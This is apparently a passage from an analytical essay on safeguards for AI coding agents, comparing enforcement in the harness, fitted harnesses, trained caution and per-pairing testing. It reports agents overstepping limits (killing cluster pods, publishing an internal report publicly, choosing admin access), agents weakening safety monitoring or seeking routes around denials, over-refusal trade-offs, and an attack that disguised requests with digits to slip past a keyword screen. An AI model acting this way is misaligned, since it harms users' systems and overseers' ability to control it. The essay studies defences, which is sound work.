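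The published description omits the permission mode, so it is unclear whether the agent was in effect asking a person for approval or acting recklessly. Anthropic responded by tuning the classifier to block this kind of deletion unless the user has clearly asked for it.

In a more serious case, published in August 2026, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of programs running together on a computing cluster) during a long session inside Anthropic. It also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs using hundreds of specialised processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran, and nothing was lost.

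Anthropic describes two other blocked actions. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. When asked to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full administrative control. The user's request was clear and narrow in both cases, so lost or vague instructions are a less likely explanation than in the branch case. The choice of billing role could be an ordinary error, since a model might choose a role that it knows will work. The attempt to publish the report looks more like a habit of finding another way to finish the task.

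These three cases illustrate the earlier point about supervision, because they would not appear in a record of losses. They are consistent with a model that relies on a reviewer to catch its mistakes, but nobody has reported whether Claude would have been more careful in the same sessions without one. Anthropic also chose these cases to show that auto mode works, so they don't show what the classifier let through.

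Other companies may have had similar cases and kept them private. Replit's case became famous partly because the user had a public following. Developers do sometimes publish unflattering incidents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened safety monitoring during routine work. But published incidents include only those that people noticed and chose to report.

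In a sample of nearly a million tool calls made through Anthropic's service for developers, only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all calls in the sample came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard. Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds because the model that classified the calls sometimes wrongly labeled them as having a person in the loop. Anthropic also can't tell whether a given call affected a real system or was part of a test.

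### Runs with nobody present

Approval prompts make long unattended work difficult because the agent stops until someone answers. At Gusto, work across several code repositories used to stall whenever the agent needed access to another folder, and auto mode removed that delay. Vorwerck reports that, across all Claude Code use, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. That increase mostly reflects the missing prompts, and it doesn't show whether the model has become better at deciding when to stop.

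Nuro runs agents overnight on tasks with a measurable goal, such as reducing the errors its test suite flags. Zhou started one at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and proposed three code changes for him to review. This shows that an agent can work for hours without stalling on a question. But the task suited unattended work, because the agent could measure its own progress and a person would check the results before anyone used them.

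In Anthropic's data, more than a third of Claude's stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, which suggests that an agent would stall at such choices in less convenient tasks. The model should stop before a risky step, but in an unattended run it could often make these choices itself by picking the approach that is easier to undo and noting the alternative.

Anthropic counted these stops before it released auto mode. Repeating the count in auto mode would show whether the nudge against asking questions mainly reduces needless questions or also reduces requests for approval before risky actions. This matters because Anthropic also penalised unnecessary questions when it trained the released version of Mythos 5.

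Harnesses also differ in what they do after repeatedly blocking an agent's actions. In March 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Code ended a non-interactive run after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total, because there was nobody to ask. In its current documentation, Anthropic says that Claude Code still refuses the action but lets the model keep working. Codex instead ends the current turn after repeated denials, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

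Letting the agent continue after a denial avoids losing a night's work to a false alarm, but it also gives the agent more chances to find a route that the classifier doesn't recognise as dangerous. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex goes on to find an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. When an agent doesn't find one and nobody is present, whether it gives up or looks for a way round the denial depends on the model.

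Neither outcome would be easy to see in the published statistics. Anthropic's study of autonomy measures how long Claude works before it stops, regardless of whether it finished, had a question or was interrupted. An overnight run that stalled on a needless question after ten minutes would be recorded the same way as a task completed in ten minutes.

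## Proposed remedies and the evidence for each

In an unattended run, a user's files survive only if the model never issues a harmful command or the harness blocks it. In the deletion example, that means lowering *p* or *q*. Proposals for safer agents differ in which of the two they target and in how well they would keep working if the model or harness changed.

### Enforcing safety in the harness

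*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the harness should enforce safety because training can't guarantee it. The proposed "contract" has two parts. The first prevents harm with sandboxes, approval prompts, tool restrictions and monitors. The second requires the harness to check evidence of good work, such as a fresh run of the tests, before it accepts a task as finished.

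One argument for enforcing limits in the harness rests on how training and harness rules fail. Training optimises a statistical stand-in for what people want, over a limited set of situations, and its failures can go unnoticed. A rule that a person must approve every shell command applies in all situations, and developers can see a violation and fix it. If the harness always blocks an action, the chance that it allows the action (*q*) is zero. The chance that the action happens (*p* × *q*) is then also zero, however likely the model is to attempt it (*p*).

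Ng and colleagues call evidence "hard" if a fixed procedure can check it without trusting anything the model wrote. One of their examples is a rule that a database change must be reversible within ten minutes, which the harness checks against a saved copy. A similar rule for files would have protected the photographs in `scans`, since the harness would block the deletion until it had a copy it could restore. Of the 12 agent systems whose public documentation they examined, only GitHub's Copilot coding agent and a benchmark called OSWorld had something like a check on evidence before accepting finished work.

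Their main support is a survey of 52 publicly reported incidents between March 2016 and January 2026. They judged that a working harness could have fully prevented 40 of them and reduced the harm in 11. Only one, involving Meta's game-playing system CICERO, seemed to be mainly a problem with the model's goals. They made these judgments after the incidents, when it is easy to name a check that would have helped, and they don't claim to have proved the cause of each one. The survey also did not examine whether a more careful model would have avoided the same harm. In *V³AST-Bench*, harm fell sharply between two versions of Claude, which suggests that the model matters too.

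The strongest objection is that someone has to install the safeguards and keep them on. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* found that many safeguards are off by default. Many Claude Code users also turn approvals off. An agent may also change its own settings. Bai and colleagues found that tasks involving the harness's configuration were the most vulnerable to attack in all three harnesses they tested. In Anthropic's hacking exercises, the operators wrongly believed they had closed the network.

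A harness also can't judge every action. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) lists three points where software can intercept what an agent does, but none of them reveals whether a message to a legitimate customer is fraudulent. A hook inside the harness has access to the most information, but developers must write it separately for each harness. A program between the harness and its tools works across harnesses but has access only to the tool calls. A proxy on the connection to the model's provider has to reconstruct the meaning of each action from network traffic.

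Ng and colleagues accept part of this. They propose that the harness ask a person before consequential steps, such as sending an email, when no checkable standard exists. But users approve nearly everything, and in an unattended run nobody is there to answer. They also exclude malicious operators from the contract's scope.

### Fitting the harness to the model

Strict enforcement can make an agent useless, and models differ in how much enforcement they need. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds a separate harness for each combination of model and type of work. A coding model drafts the harness, studies the harness's failures and revises it. The harness includes written policies and code that can block actions. A reviewer that never sees the test tasks rejects rules that an attacker could avoid by renaming a file or rewording a request.

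One study built 15 harnesses for five models working with files, finance and telecom services, and tested each on 100 new tasks. In a direct attack, the user asks for something harmful. In an indirect attack, the harmful instruction is hidden in material the agent reads.

| Average over 15 combinations | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
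| No defence | 50.9% | 40.4% | 83.1% |
| Progent, one fixed design | 14.7% | 6.3% | 56.4% |
| Fitted harness | 12.6% | 7.4% | 79.8% |

The fitted harnesses were about as safe as the best fixed design, but they reduced usefulness by 3.3 points instead of 26.7. The safety improvement was statistically significant in 13 of the 15 combinations. In the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 already resisted nearly every attack.

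Some results were worse than the average. With DeepSeek V4-Flash working on files, the fitted harness reduced the success rate of direct attacks only from 94.3% to 74.3%. In finance, 9 of 15 attempts to get the agent to send a client a scam message worked both with and without the fitted harness, because the user had asked for a message to that client and only its content was harmful.

The harnesses also protected against attacks differently. For file work, Sonnet 4.6 received a reminder to distrust tool results and two checks by a separate copy of itself. GLM-5, which complied with attacks more often, received fixed filters that blocked dangerous commands whatever the model concluded. A light harness therefore relies on the model's learned caution. If that caution depended on the old harness, or weakened in an update, the operator would have removed the enforcement that could have compensated.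 If the operator updated the checking copy too, it would share the fault.

Li and colleagues showed that a fitted harness can carry over to new tasks. Four other projects have tried the harder test of moving a harness to another model, using harnesses that improved themselves automatically. *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) and *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describe harnesses that include enforcement code. The harness in *Enmo Safety* (Khan, K. S. and colleagues, 2026) works largely through instructions to the model, and *SafeEvolve* refined only instructions and stored skills.

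| Harness | Developed on | Moved unchanged to | Result, compared with no added harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SHE* | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2, MiniMax M2.7 | Safer overall, with similar usefulness |
| *Evolution Under Fire* | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Attack success fell from 32.1% to 0.9% |
| *Enmo Safety*, first version | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Harmful requests succeeded more often, 10.7% against 1.3% |
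| *SafeEvolve* | Qwen3.5-4B | Models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters | Little gain for the smallest; the largest became safer but sometimes less useful |

Most of these moves worked, which counts against the idea that every model needs its own harness. The exception was the move from Haiku to GPT-5.3-Codex. Haiku had refused many harmless tasks, so the automatic process added instructions to refuse less. GPT-5.3-Codex had refused no harmless requests in the same tests, and the instructions seem to have acted as permission to do harm. The increase in harm was measured in one run on 150 items and was not statistically significant.

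Khan and colleagues then rewrote the harness and accepted a change only if it made neither model less safe. On 290 fresh items, GPT-5.3-Codex gave unsafe results on 1.9% of attacks with the new harness and 2.3% without it. They had also corrected the model that scored the answers, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

Updating the harness while keeping the same model can also cause problems. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) studies models that carry out tasks on web pages. Through training, the models learned preferences among actions that were specific to the training harness. Presenting the same choices differently could make a trained model fail most tasks, even when the best action was unchanged. A new harness that allowed several clicks at once lowered the model's score at first, but after further training the model did better than before. These results concern task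 success, and caution could be affected differently.

Refitting the harness after each update is feasible, but the full cost is unclear. Li and colleagues logged $328.74 for running the five target models through the search, the comparisons and the final tests. The log is incomplete, and it also omits the cost of running the model that designed the harnesses. That model processed about 2.6 billion tokens, nearly all of them reused from earlier requests.

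### Training caution that survives a change of harness

Anthropic says it wants its models to behave well when other safeguards fail. The two main approaches are to vary the safeguards during training, so that no single one becomes a reliable cue, and to teach the reasons for caution. The best evidence for teaching reasons comes from Anthropic's advice chats, though the tests involved flagrant wrongdoing. Varying the safeguards has worked for simulated robots and small game-playing agents, but nobody appears to have published the equivalent experiment on a language model's caution.

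Training caution into the model is appealing because the model keeps that caution wherever an operator runs it, including places with no safeguards. Li and colleagues' main objection is that training makes good behaviour more likely but provides no boundary independent of the model. An operator can read a rule in a harness, but can observe a trained disposition only in the situations somebody has tested.

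Training can also make a model needlessly cautious. Experiments with SafeEvolve, which refines a harness and trains the model to use it, give some idea of how much usefulness is lost. The harm score below measures how far the model carried out harmful requests from the AgentHarm benchmark, and the usefulness score covers the benchmark's harmless requests.

| Model and treatment | Harm score | Usefulness score |
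|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, untreated | 56.45 | 83.09 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, improved skills in the harness only | 16.80 | 77.46 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, improved skills and training | 12.27 | 71.31 |
| Qwen3-4B, untreated | 34.96 | 43.57 |
| Qwen3-4B, AgentAlign training | 2.85 | 15.84 |
| Qwen3-4B, improved skills and training | 15.47 | 63.43 |

For Qwen3.5-4B, the harness alone produced most of the safety gain. Adding training lowered the harm score by another 4.5 points but also lowered usefulness by about 6 points. AgentAlign, a method that trains only the model, nearly eliminated harm in Qwen3-4B by making it much less useful. Combining the harness with training made the same model both safer and more useful, so improving safety does not have to make a model needlessly cautious.

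*SafeEvolve* presents the training as moving the harness's guidance into the model. But the model could see that guidance during training and might have learned mainly to follow it. Deleting the safety instructions and skills after training and repeating the tests would show how much of the guidance the model had absorbed.

Whether some needless caution is worth accepting depends on how often the model will run unprotected. Developers rarely know this in advance, and the share of unprotected runs can rise after release as users turn off approvals.

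### Telling the model which safeguards are active

A model could avoid both recklessness and needless caution if it were told which protections it had. The simplest version of this remedy is Joshi's rule that every factual claim in a prompt should be true for the session. OpenAI already tells Codex models about their sandbox and approval settings.

Such descriptions are hard to keep accurate when developers write them by hand and the settings change. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) proposes a record that could help. Before each run, the harness fixes a list of what the agent may do, which skills are active, how isolated it is, and which versions of the model and policies are in use. If the run doesn't qualify, the harness rejects it before the agent acts. The record is meant for checking and replaying runs, but a harness could also use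 it to generate the model's description of its safeguards, so developers wouldn't have to update that description by hand.

A record of the settings shows what the operator intended, which may not match the actual environment. The network in Anthropic's exercises was open because of a configuration mistake, so a description generated from the intended settings would still have falsely said that the model had no outside access. The harness would need to test the boundary, for instance by trying to reach an outside address before telling the model that it can't.

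Automatically improving a harness can also introduce false statements. Khan and colleagues' system wrote and accepted an instruction for the model to treat the listed tools and accounts as available in a sandbox. The instruction helped on the test tasks, where the tools existed only as text. An operator who copied it into a product with real accounts would be giving the model much the same false statement that preceded the incidents at Anthropic.

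A true statement from the harness can also mislead the model. In a later version, a keyword screen checked each request, and if it found nothing, the harness told the model that no sign of harm had been detected and that it should complete the task. The screen caught only 4 of 25 harmful tool tasks. Khan and colleagues then disguised harmful requests by replacing letters with digits, which the screen could not read. Claude Haiku 5.5 completed none of these tasks without the harness and 16% with it. For MAI Code 1.1 Flash, the rate rose from 12% to 28%.

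This is unusually direct evidence that a model can become less cautious because a safeguard appears to have cleared a request. The message also told the model to go ahead, so the effect may be partly obedience. When the researchers reworded the message so that it no longer implied the request was safe, the rates fell to 0% and 8%. Removing or rewording it also made the four tested models refuse 4 to 28 percentage points more of the harmless tool tasks. Each group had only 25 tasks, so one task changes a rate by four points and the effect sizes are rough.

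A model should be told what a safeguard covers and what it misses. For example, telling it that "a keyword filter found nothing, and it misses most harmful requests" gives it a reason to keep checking. Naming the gaps could also help a model trying to get around the safeguard, which is a reason to enforce the most important limits whatever the model has been told.

### Testing each pairing of model and harness

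Bai and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the deployed configuration, since the ranking of models changed from one harness to another. If so, developers should test the combination of model and harness that people will use. Liu and colleagues propose that a harness should be called safe to deploy only if the agent stays within its permissions, reaches its goal by valid steps, and still does both when the tester adds hidden instructions, ambiguous goals or tool errors. Removing a safeguard would be a natural addition to these tests.

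Some published tests already do part of this. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports results with and without its confirmation policy, and the comparison Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs included modes with approvals off. Neither covers the harnesses that other companies build around the same models. No published standard appears to require results for each pairing of model and harness, or a new test when either changes.

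The main obstacle is the number of runs required. To be 95% confident that a pairing causes a particular kind of harm in fewer than 1% of runs, a tester needs about 300 runs with no failures. Testing Feng and colleagues' 51 combinations this way, in three permission modes each, would take 45,900 runs for one kind of harm. A certificate would also go out of date quickly, since an update can change a harness's default permission mode, as one did in Claude Code.

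Small tests are cheaper but can lead developers to reject good harnesses. Khan and colleagues rejected one candidate because Haiku gave one more unsafe result with it than before, even though Haiku failed fewer items overall. In a later test on new items, GPT-5.3-Codex gave no unsafe results with the rejected candidate, compared with 1.9% with the version they kept. Stopping tests of hopeless candidates early saves money without this problem. Li and colleagues used 43.6% fewer evaluation tokens that way and would have chosen the same harness as without early stopping in all 22 cases they replayed. However, their method was designed to find the best of several candidates, while a release test has to estimate how often the chosen one fails.

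Developers could limit the work by fully testing common pairings of model and harness and running a short set of checks after each update. These checks should include cases with approvals removed, because the harness would otherwise hide a change in the model's disposition.

### Where the remedies conflict

Enforcement works best in use when it is reliable, but a reliable safeguard in training can teach the model to depend on it. One answer is to penalise the model whenever the harness has to stop a harmful action. In the earlier illustration, let *k* be that penalty. The highest acceptable risk becomes

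*b* / ((1 − *g*) × *L* + *g* × *k*)

With *b* = 1, *L* = 100 and *g* = 0.9, the limit is 10% when *k* is 0 and about 5% when *k* is 10. At *k* = 100, a blocked attempt is penalized as heavily as real harm, and the limit falls to 1%, the right level for a harness without the safeguard. The model is then equally careful with or without the safeguard, so it also turns down actions that would be worth taking when the safeguard is there.

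Developers could avoid that drawback by mixing protected and unprotected tasks in training and always telling the model which kind it was in, so that it could learn a different limit for each. But the model would then depend on those descriptions being accurate, because if it had never seen a false one, it would have little reason to doubt them. Developers might therefore include a few tasks with false descriptions that the evidence contradicts, and reward the model for stopping to report the discrepancy.

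Those tasks would have to be simulated, because no responsible developer would let a model practise on a real company's systems. Anthropic already suspects that simulated training teaches models to assume nothing is real. The reward would therefore have to depend on how the model treated the apparent outsiders, and give no credit for correctly guessing that they were invented.
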